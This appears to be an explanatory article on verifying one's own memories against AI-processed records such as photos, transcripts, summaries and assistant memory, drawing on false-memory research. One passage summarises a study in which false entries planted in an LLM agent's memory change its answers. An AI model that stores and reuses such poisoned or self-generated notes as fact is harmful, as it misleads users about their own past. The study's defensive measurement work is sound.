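# Verifying Your Own Past Experiences When AI Systems Keep the Records

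## What it means to check your own past

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory for the events of their own life. People have long checked it against external stores of information, such as diaries, letters, account books and photographs. Phones and online accounts have added photo libraries, voice recordings and location histories, much of which accumulates without the owner deciding to keep it. AI systems now edit, transcribe, summarise and sort much of this material. When someone compares their memory of an evening with a record of it, either may have changed since.

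Plans for a complete personal record go back at least to 1945, when the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, an imagined machine that would hold all of a person's books, records and communications. Microsoft researchers later built something close to it. *Save Everything* (Tan, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes MyLifeBits, a database of the computer engineer Gordon Bell's documents, web pages, phone calls and keystrokes, and SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that takes pictures by itself. A continuous, largely automatic record like this is called a lifelog.

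They also tried SenseCam with one patient, Mrs. B., who after a brain inflammation typically lost all recall of an event within about a week. She went through the pictures of nine events repeatedly with her husband, and three months after last seeing them she could still recall 76 percent of the key points. When she used a written diary for other events, she could recall nothing after one month. Mr. B. chose the key points himself and marked his wife's answers against them, so his word settled what had happened, whereas two relatives in an everyday dispute have nobody to settle it for them.

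### A dinner with Ana

Suppose you remember your cousin Ana promising at a dinner two years ago to repay a loan. You have a photo from the dinner, but Ana is not in it. You also have your phone's location history and a voice recording that an AI system has transcribed and summarized.

Ana's absence from the photo doesn't prove she wasn't there, since she may have taken it, arrived later or sat outside the frame. The location history tracks your phone, so it doesn't show where Ana was. The transcript and summary are direct evidence about the promise, but software transcribed the audio and then shortened the text, and either step could have removed a promise or added one.

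Checking can fail in two ways. You can accept a false record, such as a photo edited to remove Ana, over what you saw. Or you can abandon a true memory because an authoritative person or source contradicts it. The second failure gets less attention than the first, which is what warnings about fakes mostly address.

In *Disowned recollections*, Mazzoni, Clark and Nash (2014) tried to make people disbelieve true memories. Twenty-four participants copied 28 simple actions, such as saluting or clapping, on camera. Two days later they watched genuine clips from the session. A few hours after that, the researchers falsely told them that two of the clips were fakes and that they had never performed those actions. Participants then believed less strongly that they had performed the two actions, but their feeling of remembering them barely changed. On eight-point scales, they rated memory at least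 two points higher than belief for 29 percent of the disputed actions, compared with 10 percent of the undisputed comparison actions they had performed.

Psychologists call the result a nonbelieved memory, a vivid recollection that a person still has but no longer believes to be true. A memory of a promise about money might well hold up better, because the actions in the experiment were forgettable and the experimenter was the only outside source of information. Still, nonbelieved memories are common. In an earlier survey of more than 1,500 adults, which Mazzoni and colleagues also report, over a fifth had a vivid memory of an event that they no longer believed in, and the main reason they gave was that somebody had told them it never happened. Nobody knows how many of those memories were true.

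### How remembering works

Remembering an event is more like rebuilding it than playing back a recording. Schacter (2022), in *Media, technology, and the sins of memory*, links this idea mainly with the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 documented how people distort stories when they recall them. On the current account, the brain keeps pieces of an event and assembles them into a plausible whole when the person thinks back, and general knowledge and later information can get mixed in. *Re-conceptualizing free will for the 21st century* notes that a memory of a specific event apparently changes with each recollection because current information mixes with the older impressions.

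*Time in mind* (2026) reviews a hypothesis that memory works this way because its main job is to supply details that people can recombine to imagine future events. A system that is good at recombining details is less suited to reproducing them exactly.

People fill some gaps in memory with what they expect. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell describe an experiment in which people waited briefly in an office and later had to recall what was in it. They tended to remember books, which are common in offices but weren't in this one, and to forget odd things that were there, such as a skull. If Ana comes to every family dinner, you might remember her at this one even if she wasn't there.

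Source monitoring is the process of judging where a mental image came from, such as experience, a photo, a story or imagination. Memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from what the memory contains. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who recalls the sound of a news story but no pictures, and who may conclude that it came from the radio. Memories of real events tend to have more sights, sounds and sense of place than memories of imagined ones, which tend to have more traces of the mental effort that produced them. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so vividness makes a memory more likely to be genuine but doesn't prove that it is.

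Most of these judgements are quick and go unnoticed. Slower ones draw on other facts. Johnson and Mitchell give a case much like Ana's, in which a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party conflicts with the knowledge that Frank was out of town. People tend to make this extra effort when a mistake would have consequences for them. Ana may have made the promise, but on the phone a month later, and your memory may have moved it to the dinner table. Or you may have rehearsed the conversation you meant to have with her and now remember the rehearsal. The same mental process produces both correct and mistaken attributions, and you can't reliably identify the mistakes by introspection.

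Memory can be reconstructive and still be reliable, as *Why might animals remember?* (2024) points out, and procedures designed to produce errors in a laboratory reveal little about how often errors occur in ordinary life. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) tested younger and older adults' free recall of complex real-world experiences, days to years later, and checked the details against what had happened. The details people recalled were 93 to 95 percent accurate, far above what memory scientists had estimated in a survey. But people recalled at best about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

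For the dinner, the high accuracy is a reason to keep considering your memory of Ana when the first record contradicts it. Because people forget most remarks, failing to recall one in the transcript is poor evidence that the transcript is wrong. But Diamond, in *How accurate is our memory?*, limits the result to fairly "clean" conditions, free of misinformation, leading questions and easily confused events. Two years of family argument about a loan would not meet those conditions. Misleading information that a person encounters after an event, including in a record, can change their memory of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

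### Three questions about a record

Checking a file involves three questions: first, whether it has changed since a given moment (integrity); second, where it came from and what anyone has done to it since (provenance); and third, whether it gives a true and complete picture of the event (truth). People confuse these questions when they call a photo "real". Technical tools help far more with integrity and provenance than with truth.

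Three technical terms come up constantly:

- A **hash** is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file. In practice any change to the file, even to a single pixel, produces a different hash. Someone who kept the hash of the dinner photo from two years ago can compute it again today and compare.
- A **digital signature** is a value that a person or device makes with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check who signed the file and that it is unchanged since.
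- **Metadata** is data stored with a file about it, such as time, place and device. In Detroit, metadata from phone photos, Facebook and cell towers helped to clear a convicted man, Derrick Bunkley, as his lawyer recounts (Baker, in *How Metadata from Facebook, Cell Phone Photos, and Cell Towers*).

C2PA, the main open standard for signed photographs, combines these parts. Its signed data, which users know as Content Credentials, list actions such as "created" or "edited" and use a hash to tie the list to a particular file. According to the standards body behind it (C2PA, 2025), Content Credentials can show that provenance data are well formed, have not been tampered with and come from a signer on a known list, but not that the data are "true". The history can also have gaps, since a program may change a file without updating its credentials.

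A record can pass checks of integrity and provenance and still be misleading. In 1917, in Cottingley in northern England, the teenager Elsie Wright and her nine-year-old cousin Frances Griffiths borrowed Elsie's father's camera and took well-known pictures that appeared to show them among fairies. Harold Snelling, a photographer who examined the pictures, called them "genuine unfaked photographs of single exposure", as the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Cottingley Fairies* reports. Before the girls took three more in 1920, their promoter Edward Gardner marked the photographic plates to guard against trickery, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The Cottingley Fairies*.

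People knew which camera had taken the pictures and which girls had used it. *Power at play in paranormal history* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that for the first four pictures, Elsie had drawn the fairies, cut them out and mounted them on pins, so nobody needed to doctor a plate. The fifth was a double exposure. Snelling had also wrongly ruled out paper models. Elsie's father, who knew the girls, had asked at the start why there were "bits of paper" in the picture.

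Location data can mislead even when no one has tampered with it. Police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for murder and told him that his phone placed him at the scene "without a doubt". The data came from Google. Molina told ABC15 in *Valley man suing Avondale police for false arrest* that he had once logged in to his Google account on someone else's phone, so the account was in two places that night. The Harvard Law Review's *If You Build It, They Will Come* reports that he spent six days in jail although several witnesses confirmed his alibi. His lawsuit alleges that police had known for months that the data often showed him in two places at once, according to Phoenix New Times. A location history tracks devices and accounts, so its owner still has to establish who was using them.

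Sometimes the device itself composes a scene that never existed at any single moment. PetaPixel's *'One in a Million' iPhone Photo* (2023) describes a phone picture of the British actor Tessa Coates trying on a wedding dress before two mirrors, in which she and her two reflections all hold different poses. Coates insisted that it was a real photo, and she was right in the sense of integrity and provenance. An Apple store technician attributed it to an "AI decision" by the phone. PetaPixel's *Mystery of 'One in a Million' iPhone Photo Solved* (2023) gives the likelier explanation that the person taking the picture had accidentally switched to panorama mode, which joins slices from successive moments.

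### Four ways a record goes wrong

Most people think first of deliberate tampering by someone else. A relative with access to a shared album could erase Ana from the photo, or an intruder could rewrite the transcript. Tan and colleagues warned in 2007 that a personal store becomes very vulnerable once its owner connects it to a network. A hash helps you detect such tampering if you made it before the change and kept it where the other person could not replace it.

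Software can alter a record without anyone intending harm, and often without anyone knowing. Coates's panorama, for example, was altered as it was captured, so a hash can't reveal the change because there is no earlier file to compare. Other alterations happen later and affect only the metadata. Tan and colleagues found that some photo-editing programs erased the date a picture was taken, which was probably the most important attribute in their database. In Ana's case, a dinner photo without its date might be from a different dinner.

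You may also have made the edit yourself and forgotten it. Perhaps you cropped the picture two years ago to get a better portrait of your grandmother, and removed Ana along with the left-hand edge. A search for a forger would find nobody, and a provenance record would lead back to your own phone, as you would expect for an unaltered photo. This is a failure of source monitoring applied to a file, because you mistake your own edit for what the camera recorded.

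Keeping or showing only some records leaves the surviving files unaltered. Google once set the auto-delete option in Timeline, which stores location history, to 18 months, according to a notice quoted in *Google Kills the Geofence Capability* on the blog emptywheel. At that setting, the record of a dinner two years ago would be gone unless the owner had extended the period or turned auto-delete off. Records are also lost by accident. One of the MyLifeBits researchers lost months of captured data when a hard drive failed, and kept rediscovering the gap when searching the archive.

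The records a system shows you can matter as much as the ones it keeps, because looking at a record affects your memory. Schacter describes an experiment in which people performed simple actions, such as pounding a nail into wood, and then reviewed photos of some of them. They later remembered the photographed actions better, but remembered the other actions worse than people who had seen no photos. Similarly, a phone that keeps showing you the one picture without Ana could weaken your memory of whatever was outside the frame.

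## How a personal record changes between the event and the moment you consult it

A personal record can pass through six stages before you look at it. A camera or microphone captures the event, and someone may edit the file. Software may then transcribe speech, summarise the text, select which items to show you and answer questions about them. Few records go through all six. The dinner photo probably went through capture, editing and selection, and the recording of Ana's promise through capture, transcription and summarising. You can't work out what the software did at a given stage unless the material that went into it still exists.

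### Capture

A phone often makes one photo from several exposures. According to Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, when you zoom in, a Pixel phone takes a burst of pictures and combines them. Because your hand moves slightly between frames, together they hold more detail than any single frame. Beyond 30x magnification, and up to 120x, the Pixel 11 Pro uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with new pixels.

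Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) show how such processing can go wrong in *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*. In one example, AI zoom turned the letters R and M on a licence plate into A and N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another, it changed the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of their mouth and teeth. AI brightening of a dark scene made a QR code unreadable. The researchers, most of whom worked at Samsung, consider most invented detail, such as crisper edges and textures, harmless. But someone reading the licence plate would have little reason to doubt it, because the picture came straight from a camera. Similarly, a heavily zoomed picture of a small figure at the far end of the restaurant is weak evidence that the figure is Ana.

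Whether you can undo this depends on what the phone saved at the time. The Pixel 10 Pro, last year's model, keeps the unprocessed photo alongside the AI-zoomed one, according to Android Authority. Masud and colleagues propose a more compact method. While the phone still has the image from before the AI step, it adjusts a tiny neural network to that image and stores the 180-kilobyte network in the photo's metadata. Running the network on the finished photo produces an approximation of the earlier image. In tests on public image collections, their figures correspond to a typical error of four to seven levels on a 256-level brightness scale. The phone has to do this when it takes the picture, so the method doesn't work on existing photos. The researchers also did not address how to protect the stored network from tampering.

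A phone may also combine faces from different moments in a group photo. *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10* (Thompson, 2025) describes Auto Best Take, which searches up to 150 frames for one in which everybody looks good and builds a composite if it finds none. Google offers it on the Pixel 10 and 11, although a reviewer at Android Authority couldn't get it to work properly. In the manual version, Best Take, the owner taps a face and picks another expression. Like Tessa Coates's panorama, the result shows a moment that never happened, but here the feature is designed to do this. That hardly matters if you want to know who came to dinner, but it could mislead you about whether Ana looked upset when somebody mentioned money.

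A composite can even be better evidence than a single frame. Thompson also describes Add Me, which joins two pictures from the same session so that the person who took the first one appears in the group. If Ana took the dinner photo, Add Me could place her beside people she was standing opposite. The picture would show her in the wrong spot but correctly record that she was at the dinner.

The newest Pixel phones also choose when to take the picture. Google's *Stay present while taking pictures with Magic Capture on Pixel 11* (2026) describes a mode that analyses almost 400 frames in a typical session and turns some into photos, for example of "a great smile" or "a genuine laugh". In 9to5Google's *Pixel 11's Magic Capture perfectly solves a very modern parenting dilemma*, the reviewer filmed two minutes of a seven-year-old singing and got five photos, chosen for reasons that "aren't quite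 clear". A mode that looks for smiles will tend to make an evening look happier than it was. The phone keeps the video, so you can pull out other moments later, although the reviewer noticed skipped frames in it.

Sources disagree on whether Magic Capture crops the stills without asking. Google describes cropping and straightening as opt-in, but Android Central's *Magic Capture is the best camera feature in a decade* reports that the phone crops and rotates by default unless the owner turns this off. The setting is worth checking for anyone who relies on these photos to show who was present, because cropping can remove people at the edges.

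### Editing

Google Photos and Apple's Photos app now both let people remove and invent parts of a picture. In Google Photos, Magic Eraser removes things, Reimagine replaces a selected area with whatever the user describes, and Auto frame can extend a picture cropped too tightly. People can also type or speak the change they want, according to Google's *Edit your photos*. On iPhones with iOS 27, Clean Up removes objects and reconstructs the background behind them with generative AI, as MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App* explains. Extend adds space around the subject, and Reframe changes the perspective after the photo is taken. An Apple manager said in an interview that reframing generates new content only where the perspective has shifted, 9to5Mac reports. That limits how much the software invents, but the invented part might be where someone was sitting.

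What you can go back to depends on the tool and sometimes on which button somebody pressed. Google and iPhone Life's *How to Extend a Photo on Your iPhone with iOS 27* describe these ways back:

| Tool | What it saves | A way back to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, "Save" | The edit, applied to the photo itself | Tap Revert |
| Google Photos, "Save as copy" | A second photo | Open the first photo, if nobody has deleted it; the copy has no way back |
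| Extend on the iPhone | The widened photo | Tap the notice that appears when the tool finishes |

If you use iCloud Photos, any edit appears on all your devices, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Google Photos also syncs edits when backup is on. So if your phone, tablet and laptop all show a dinner without Ana, they may all be showing the same edited photo. An independent source would be a photo someone else took, or a copy that left your account before the edit.

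In a shared Google Photos album, only the owner of the original can edit a photo, so a relative could erase Ana from their own picture but not from yours.

A photo's date is easy to change. If someone edits it in Google Photos, the app shows the new date, but a downloaded or shared copy may still carry the one the camera saved. If you doubt a date, you can download the file and compare its date with the one in the app. A mismatch can have an innocent explanation, such as a camera set to the wrong time, so it is a reason to look further but doesn't prove which date is right.

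Apps can also animate a still picture, adding movement the camera didn't record. Google Photos turns a still into a "cinematic photo", and more powerful generators produce short, plausible video clips from a single image. Such clips can increase false memories, as the next section explains.

People also edit their own photos, although most discussion of edited photos is about deception. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people in Australia to each bring three meaningful photos, roughly one, five and ten years old. Participants edited the photos by typing instructions to an AI tool, guided by four prompts, including one about how they had felt and one about whether the photo matched their memory. They made 133 requests, of which 16 failed.

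People made only ten requests mainly to make the photo match their memory. More often, they wanted to strengthen a mood (29 requests) or make the story clearer to others (25). But these aims overlapped. One woman remembered an unbearably hot day that looked overcast in her photo, so she added sunshine. She may well have been right about the heat, which a photo doesn't record, but anyone who looks at the picture in ten years, including her, will take the sunshine as evidence of the weather. On average, participants rated the few weather edits 4.75 out of 5 for realness, where 3 meant as real as the original.

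Nine of the twelve participants considered changes to a person's identity unacceptable, especially changes to faces, but most were relaxed about changes to the background. That is understandable, but background changes can make the past harder to check, because the background often shows where and when a picture was taken. One woman removed a crowd and found that the tool had also removed the pier she recognised the place by. Seven participants noticed losses of this kind. Eight asked to remove distractions such as passers-by, and a cousin at the edge of a portrait could easily count as a distraction too.

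Eight participants worried that convincing edits might change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip and asked the tool to put her own hat back on her in the photo, so that she would look more energetic. She later realised that if the edited photo stayed on her phone, she might forget the swap. The study didn't test whether anyone's memory changed, since each participant came for a single session of about 90 minutes. It also doesn't show how often people make such edits at home, because the researchers had invited them to edit. Participants could decline, and they skipped 39 of the 144 editing tasks. They most often skipped the task of making a photo match their memory, because it already did or they didn't remember the event vividly.

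### Transcription

Transcription software turns a recording into text. iPhone owners can record and transcribe phone calls, and the Pixel 11 has a transcription feature called Rambler, which Google (2026) says is built for the way people naturally talk. Meeting note-taking tools and wearable recorders transcribe longer conversations.

Engineers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

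word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

The error rate counts every word equally, so it is a poor guide to whether you can trust one particular sentence. Suppose Ana said, "I will not pay you back before the summer," and the software missed the word "not". If that were the only mistake in a 6,000-word transcript, the error rate would be below 0.02 percent, but the one sentence you needed would mean the opposite of what Ana said.

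Speech models can also add whole sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran OpenAI's speech model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of these inventions included harmful content, such as violence or false claims about people. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer. The model tested is several years old, so these results don't give an error rate for the apps people use now. They do show that a transcript can read smoothly where it is false, so you can't find such errors just by reading it.

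You can tell an invented promise in a transcript from a real one only by listening to the audio, so you lose that check if a service deletes the recording once it has the text. This setting is worth checking before an important conversation, because you can't recover the audio afterwards. The recording may also have been edited. According to Google, Audio Magic Eraser on Pixel phones reduces unwanted sounds in a video and lets the owner adjust the volume of individual speakers. It saves the result as a copy, so a transcript of the copy might miss somebody whose voice is still audible in the original.

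### Summaries

A text summary starts with any errors in the transcript and leaves out most of the words. Conditions are easily lost. If Ana said she would repay you once she had sold her car, and the summary reads "Ana will repay the loan", the software has turned a conditional promise into a firm one without inventing anything. To notice such errors, you would have to compare the summary with the transcript and the transcript with the audio.

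Software can also summarise pictures. In *Pixel Memories*, Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short visual summary of each day helps people remember it. Eleven people, aged 24.6 on average, spent four weeks wearing a clip-on camera that took a photo every 30 seconds. Software grouped each day's photos into events by appearance and location, then picked up to three per group, favouring features such as faces and visible detail. Participants watched the resulting timelapses, each under a minute long, for some days but not others. Every week they listed the events they could recall, said when each had happened and chose a photo to represent it. A program then compared the recalled times with the photos' timestamps. The analysis covered 737 events.

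The summaries made no measurable difference to how many events people recalled or how accurately they dated them. Based on the study's Bayes factors, the recall results were about 2.5 times as likely if the summaries had no effect as if they had one, and the dating results were about 1.7 times as likely. This is weak evidence, and a study of eleven people could have missed a modest benefit.

The result doesn't contradict the case of Mrs. B., who had a severe memory impairment and reviewed her SenseCam pictures repeatedly. These participants were young and watched each timelapse once. A quick daily recap may be too little, or healthy people may have less to gain.

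Two other results matter more for checking a memory. On days without a timelapse, participants judged 47 percent of the events they recalled to be unrelated to the nearest software-selected pictures. A visual summary can therefore miss about half of what its owner remembers, so an event's absence from it is only weak evidence that the event didn't happen. In 75 percent of cases, participants also overrated how accurately they had dated events, even after looking through all the photos for the week. The researchers had hidden the timestamps, so people could see that something had happened but couldn't check exactly when.

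### Selection

The selection of files you see can begin in the camera. According to Google, the Pixel's Frequent Faces option identifies the people the owner photographs most and recommends better shots of them. A cousin who visits twice a year is less likely to benefit. The owner may later add filters. The iPhone's Photos app, for example, lets people hide particular people, memories and holidays. If you hid someone after a quarrel and then forgot about the setting, you might conclude two years later that they had rarely been around.

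Missing photos can mislead people. Elagroudy and colleagues mention an experiment by Adams and colleagues in which eyewitnesses changed true testimony after finding no supporting photos in the lifelogs from their own chest-mounted cameras. The photos they did have were presumably genuine, but the eyewitnesses mistakenly treated a camera that takes occasional pictures from one angle as if it had recorded everything.

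Elagroudy and colleagues found no sign of the effect that Schacter describes, in which reviewing photos of some actions weakens memory for the others. The timelapses didn't shift the balance between recalled events that matched the chosen pictures and those that didn't, and the data were almost nine times as likely if there was no shift as if there was one. The study is closer to everyday life than the laboratory task, but it covered only one viewing of each timelapse and a delay of at most a week. Its results can't rule out an effect from an app that brings back the same picture every year.

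The safest response is to search the whole library by date instead of relying on the selection, allowing for how the app assigns photos to days. Google Photos files anything taken before 4 a.m. under the previous day, so a picture taken at 1 a.m., as the dinner ended, appears with the evening before. This is sensible, but it can confuse anyone who compares the library with a location history that starts each day at midnight.

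### Answers from a library or an assistant

People can now ask questions about their personal records instead of searching them, as with Ask Photos in Google Photos. The system finds items that seem relevant and writes an answer from them, and either step can fail. If you ask whether Ana was at the dinner and the answer is no, there may be no photo of her, or the search may have missed one where she is turning away. The originals are still there, but a confident answer gives you little reason to open them.

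According to Google, the setting that turns on Ask Photos also turns on editing by request, so someone who uses the assistant to find one of their photos can then immediately ask for it to be changed in the same app.

Many general assistants store notes from earlier conversations, such as facts and preferences, and draw on them when they answer later questions. A false note can then affect an answer even when nothing in the new question is misleading. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, measured this with multiple-choice questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. Using four language models, they compared an assistant's answers before and after false information entered its memory. Overall, 7.8 percent of the answers changed.

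Results varied widely around the average. With GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at most 0.91 percent of answers changed in any subject, while 34 percent changed in cybersecurity with Phi3-14B, an older open model. The measure counts every changed answer, including those unrelated to the false entry, so it may overstate the effect.

For personal history, however, the better model's low figure is less reassuring. The researchers use the example of a false note that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model can resist that note because it learned in training that the capital is Canberra. But if its memory contains an entry that Ana promised to repay you in March, that entry may be its only information about the loan, because it learned nothing about it in training.

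This can happen without an attacker. While drafting a message, you might mention to an assistant that Ana promised at the dinner to pay you back. Months later you ask what she promised, and the assistant repeats your own claim, which can feel like confirmation from a second source. The assistant in Sakib and Das's experiment could also store its own earlier answers and reuse them, so a mistaken answer could become part of the record behind the next one. Before relying on such an answer, it helps to ask which entry it rests on, when that entry was made and who supplied it.

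## What altered photos, videos and chatbot accounts do to memory

Reading a false note in an assistant's memory may change what you remember, even if you later delete the note. A single word can be enough to cause this misinformation effect. In an early experiment that Murphy, Ching and colleagues recount in *Face/Off* (2023), people watched a recording of a car accident and then estimated the speed of one car. They gave higher estimates when the researchers said it had "smashed" into the other car than when they said "hit". People who heard "smashed" were also more likely to report broken glass, although there was none.

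Researchers use "false memory" to mean several things, so their numbers may not measure the same thing. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) separates the belief that an event happened, the experience of recollecting it (usually a mental picture), and confidence that the picture is accurate. In one study it describes, two-thirds of participants seemed to remember nonexistent footage of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn's assassination. When the researchers asked more detailed questions, 80 percent of these apparent memories turned out to be beliefs without any recollection.

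### How a false record becomes a memory

One widely used account of how false memories form has three steps. A person accepts that an event could have happened, then forms a picture or story of it, and finally mistakes that picture or story for something they experienced. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) credits this account to the psychologists Hyman and Kleinknecht.

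Suppose a relative sends you the dinner photo after using an AI tool to put your uncle in an empty chair. He comes to most family dinners, so his presence seems plausible. The photo shows his face, his jacket and his place at the table, so you don't have to imagine them. A year later you think about the dinner and picture him sitting there. If you have forgotten that the image came from the photo, you will probably take it for a memory of the evening. This mistake is a failure of source monitoring, and it can happen even if you knew at the time that someone had edited the photo.

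People can defend against this by reasoning that they would remember the event if it had happened. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) explain how a record can weaken that defence. When people meet convincing evidence of something they don't remember, they may decide that their memory is unreliable and turn to outside sources, so the record that caused the doubt also seems to resolve it.

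### Doctored photos of childhood

*A picture is worth a thousand lies* (Wade, Garry and Read, 2002) tested whether a fake photo could lead people to remember a whole event that never happened. The participants were 20 students in New Zealand, aged 18 to 28. Relatives supplied childhood photos and confirmed that each student had never been in a hot-air balloon. The researchers cut the student and at least one family member out of real photos and pasted them into a picture of a balloon ride. In three interviews over one to two weeks, each student tried to recall the events in four photos, three genuine and one fake.

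When students couldn't remember an event, the interviewer told them this was common, asked them to close their eyes and imagine being back in the scene, and suggested they spend a few minutes on it every night.

Nobody remembered the balloon ride when they first saw the photo. By the end of the first interview, seven students remembered it at least partly, and by the end of the third, ten did. Four of the ten had clear memories of the ride. The other six added details, such as who was there or how they felt, without claiming to remember the ride itself. One student who began with "no memory whatsoever" later said that the ride had cost about ten dollars and taken off at a local school, and that Mum was probably on the ground taking the photo.

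On average, less than 30 percent of what students reported about the balloon ride came from the photo. They supplied the rest from imagination and other experiences, so you can't identify a false memory by checking whether it goes beyond the record. The students' confidence was more informative. Those with clear false memories were on average 67 percent confident that the ride had happened, compared with 91 percent for the genuine events they recalled.

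No group did the imagination exercises without the photo, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Most people also look at old photos without an interviewer. But families go through albums together and say things like "You must remember this, you loved it", which is a milder version of the same pressure.

Drouin and colleagues report that a Norwegian team repeated the experiment in 2023 with a fake photo of a ride on a Viking ship. Eight of the 20 participants developed memories of the ride, and six of those memories were clear. Across the two studies, 18 of 40 people had at least a partial false memory, and ten of them had a clear one.

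A genuine photo can also contribute to a false memory. In another experiment in Brewin and Andrews' review, 45 students heard a false story about having put Slime, a toy, in a teacher's desk at school. Some also saw a real photo of their school class. Some recollection of the prank was reported by 78 percent of those who saw the photo and 46 percent of those who didn't. When the researchers excluded mental images that participants didn't consider memories, the figures were 65 and 23 percent. The photo would have passed any test of integrity or provenance. It contained no evidence of the prank, but it may have helped students imagine the prank by giving them faces to picture.

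### Doctored videos of recent actions

A childhood balloon ride is long past, so students could easily believe they had forgotten it. Nash and Wade tried to convince people that they had done something only a few hours earlier. Thirty students at the University of Warwick answered quiz questions on a computer while a camera filmed them. They bet fake money on each answer, taking winnings from a "bank" when a green tick appeared and paying money back when they saw a red cross. The researchers then replaced the tick with a cross in a clip of a correct answer, so the student seemed to be taking money they owed.

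When the students came back, the experimenter accused all of them of taking money wrongly and said there was video evidence. Half of them also saw the doctored clip. All 30 signed a confession when asked, although signing meant losing their £6 payment.

Students may have signed without believing they had taken the money, since refusing meant a meeting with the professor in charge. So the researchers had an actor pose as another participant and ask each student in the waiting room what had happened, and they secretly recorded the conversation. Ten of the 15 students who had seen the video spoke as if they were certain they had taken the money, and the other five thought they might have. Of the 15 who had only heard about the video, nine seemed certain, one thought it possible and five showed no sign of believing it.

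One mistake is easy to accept, so Nash and Wade repeated the experiment with 30 new students and accused each of having taken money on three occasions. The video now made a much bigger difference. Eleven of the 15 students who saw it fully accepted the accusation, compared with two of the 15 who only heard about it. People may need less evidence for something that sounds like what they would do, and this result suggests that a fake recording has the most influence when the claim is hard to believe.

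These were mostly false beliefs. When the actor asked one student whether they remembered the incident, the student said, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear". Only three of the 60 students described how they had taken the money as if they knew what had happened. The experiments accused no group without mentioning video, so they don't show how many people would have believed the experimenter anyway.

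In a related 2010 study described by Murphy and colleagues, some people saw a doctored video of another participant cheating. They were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed the cheating as people who had only heard that a video existed.

### What remains after a correction

In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) tested 20 people to see whether exposing a fake record removes the memory it created. As in the later experiment by Mazzoni, Clark and Nash, each participant copied a researcher's simple actions on camera. After the participant left, the researcher filmed two more actions alone and combined this footage with shots of the participant sitting and watching.

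The doctored clips showed participants watching the researcher perform the fake actions, but not performing the actions themselves. Because participants had copied everything they watched, they could infer that they had performed these actions too. Two days later, after seeing the clips, they rated their belief that they had performed the fake actions at 5.9 on an eight-point scale and their memory of doing so at 5.8. For actions that they had neither performed nor seen in the video, both ratings were a little over 2.

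About four hours later, the researchers told participants which clips were fake. Belief ratings for the fake actions fell to 2.6, about the same as for actions that had never come up. Memory ratings fell only to 3.7, compared with 2.6 for those other actions. Participants now rated their memory higher than their belief for 42.5 percent of the fake actions, so the correction had turned some false memories into nonbelieved memories.

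Mazzoni, Clark and Nash instead undermined true memories by telling people that genuine clips were fake. The two experiments make it hard to use the feeling of remembering as a test of what happened, because the feeling persisted to some degree after both a true correction and a false one. If you still picture your uncle at the table after your relative admits to editing the photo, that mental image doesn't mean the relative is lying.

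Clark and colleagues' participants also became less sure of what they had really done. Their belief ratings for the genuine actions fell from 7.2 to 6.5, and their memory ratings fell from 7.3 to 6.5. Learning about the fakes may have made them doubt everything else in the video. But very high ratings tend to fall when people answer a second time, and the experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing about the fakes.

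A study in which twenty people rated trivial actions a few hours after a correction can't show how long such memories last. In a larger study of false childhood memories, later interviews suggested that the final explanation had worked for the vast majority of participants.

### AI-edited images and videos

In 2002 researchers needed Photoshop skills to fake a childhood event. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, used tools that anyone can now use. Their 200 participants, all US residents, looked through 24 images for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw a second set of visuals, which differed between four groups of 50. Finally, they answered a question about each original image, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure.

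In the groups that saw edited material, the researchers had altered 12 of the 24 images with Adobe's AI tools. They changed a woman's expression, for example, added a military vehicle or removed signs of melting ice. For two groups, another tool turned the images into five-second videos. The results for the 12 images that had edited versions were as follows, with confidence on a seven-point scale:

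| Second set of visuals | False answers out of 12 | Correct answers out of 12 | Confidence in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original images again | 2.27 | 7.94 | 4.54 |
| AI videos of the original images | 2.84 | 6.98 | 4.38 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 | 6.47 | 5.03 |
| AI videos of the edited images | 4.64 | 5.26 | 5.41 |

People who saw AI videos of edited images gave 2.05 times as many false answers as the control group, or about 2.4 more out of 12. The groups did not differ reliably on the 12 unedited images, which suggests that the edits caused the errors, rather than some difference between the groups.

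Animation seems to have added to the effect, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both groups that saw edited material gave reliably more false answers than the control group, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no reliable difference in the number of false answers between people who saw edited stills and people who saw videos made from them. The video group did give fewer correct answers and was more confident in its false ones.

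The images were copyright-free pictures, such as politicians shaking hands, an astronaut's portrait and views from a trip, rather than the participants' own photos. Participants had about five seconds for each image and answered a question about it only minutes later, in the same sitting. The experiment therefore shows that an edited version can interfere with memory for a picture, but it doesn't show that an edited photo changes what someone remembers of an evening they lived through.

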